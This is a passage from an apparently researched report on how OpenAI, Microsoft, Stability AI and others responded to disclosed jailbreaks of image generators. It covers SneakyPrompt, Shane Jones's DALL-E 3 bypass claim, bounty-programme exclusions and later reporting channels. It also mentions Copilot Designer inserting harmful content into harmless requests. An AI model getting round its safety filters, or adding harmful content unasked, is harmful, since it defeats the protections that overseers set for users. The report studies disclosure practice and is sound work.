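OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own computers, so it could change the filter for every user at once without telling anyone. Stability AI had no such control over Stable Diffusion 1.4, because people could download the model and run it themselves. Yang's team got its copy from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models.

Stability AI had chosen to release its models openly. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), the company told Congress that open releases let developers "freely use, integrate, or adapt" its models. The document is in the records of a congressional hearing held on 17 May 2023, three days before the preprint appeared.

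Stability AI could not alter the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that people had already downloaded, though it could publish a safer version or ask websites to stop offering the old one. The fact that the model was still vulnerable in November 2023 is therefore poor evidence that the company had ignored the warning. It could improve DreamStudio, which it ran itself, and the models it had yet to release. Adversa AI's post said the joint work with the researchers was for future models.

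### Shane Jones and DALL-E 3

A Microsoft engineer soon had a similar experience with OpenAI. On 1 December 2023 Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead, told his superiors that he had found a way past DALL-E 3's safeguards. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, they told him to report it to Microsoft's internal security team as well, and the team closed the case the same day and suggested that he try OpenAI's website.

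Jones sent OpenAI the details through its website on 9 December and heard nothing. Five days later he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He deleted it after his manager said Microsoft's legal department demanded its removal. On 30 January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state, complaining about how the companies had handled the matter. He asked for a government system for reporting AI risks that would protect employees who used it from retaliation.

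OpenAI then told GeekWire that it had "immediately investigated" Jones's report and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft came to the same conclusion about its own image generators, and added that one of its senior product leaders had passed the report on to OpenAI.

If OpenAI's account is right, it investigated Jones's report without telling him. It may have done the same with SneakyPrompt, so its failure to reply to Yang's team doesn't mean that it did nothing. The cases differ, though, because OpenAI denied that Jones's technique worked at all, while Yang's team had published pictures from DALL-E 2 and the code that produced them.

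Jones made a different complaint in March 2024, in a letter to Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool derived from DALL-E 3, sometimes added harmful content to pictures when the user had asked for something harmless. This was not a jailbreak, because nobody was trying to get round the safeguards. Microsoft replied that it had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels.

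### Where to report a jailbreak

OpenAI had a public bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders who find flaws, when the preprint came out. It had launched the scheme less than six weeks earlier, on 11 April 2023. OpenAI (2023) offered between $200 and $20,000 per finding. The scheme ran on Bugcrowd, a platform that handles such reports for companies.

Jailbreaks did not qualify for OpenAI's bug bounty program. The rules put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it also caused a security problem in a covered service, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, listed jailbreaks among the exclusions. OpenAI asked people to report such problems on a separate form, and its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

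This may help to explain why Yang's team got no reply. A copy of OpenAI's security contact details archived in April 2025 lists only the Bugcrowd portal and an email address. If the team used the same routes in 2023, its report went to people whose rules excluded it. But Yang and colleagues don't say which portal they used, and they may well have found the right form.

OpenAI's reason for the exclusion was that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". SneakyPrompt is a good example, because blocking one of its prompts is simple, but the software can find others, and a lasting fix would need a better filter or a different model. This is a reasonable argument against paying for each prompt, but it doesn't justify leaving a report unanswered, particularly one about a method that could produce any number of prompts.

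The bounty also forbade participants to disclose the flaws they submitted, which would have been a problem for an academic team with a paper to publish. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, told TechTarget that this rule was "shortsighted" and that the public should know about flaws that OpenAI chose not to fix.

OpenAI answered some outside researchers, but Yang's team was not the only one to hear nothing. For *LLM Platform Security* (2023), a study of ChatGPT add-ons, the researchers warned the company before they published. OpenAI thanked them but decided the issues were not a security risk, and it sent them to a different forum for problems with the model itself. *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023), on a jailbreak that gives chatbots a persona, describes a December 2023 report to OpenAI and Google that neither company formally acknowledged.

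In November 2025 OpenAI set a target of acknowledging security reports within three business days, but the policy excluded jailbreaks and directed them to "dedicated channels" (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026 it launched a second bounty for safety problems, such as attacks that hijack a user's AI agent. It still excluded jailbreaks in general, but would consider exceptions for flaws that led directly to harm and had a clear fix (OpenAI, 2026). A new attack like SneakyPrompt might meet the first condition but would be unlikely to meet the second.

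OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks if the possible harm is serious enough, so the difficulty of fixing them evidently doesn't rule out a reward. In 2026 it offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeated its biology safeguards, according to its invitation to the private Bio Bounty Program.

Researchers can now also go through a third party. In 2024 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, founded 0DIN, a network that pays for reports of flaws in generative AI. 0DIN (2025) lists one report of a DALL-E 3 jailbreak with a disclosure date of 13 March 2025 and a publication date of 22 August, more than five months later. Researchers who report directly to a company can still get little response. The security company Mindgard (2026) told xAI about a safety problem in its chatbot Grok on 12 June 2026 and received an automated reply the same day. Mindgard published its findings on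 14 July, and its timeline lists no further response.
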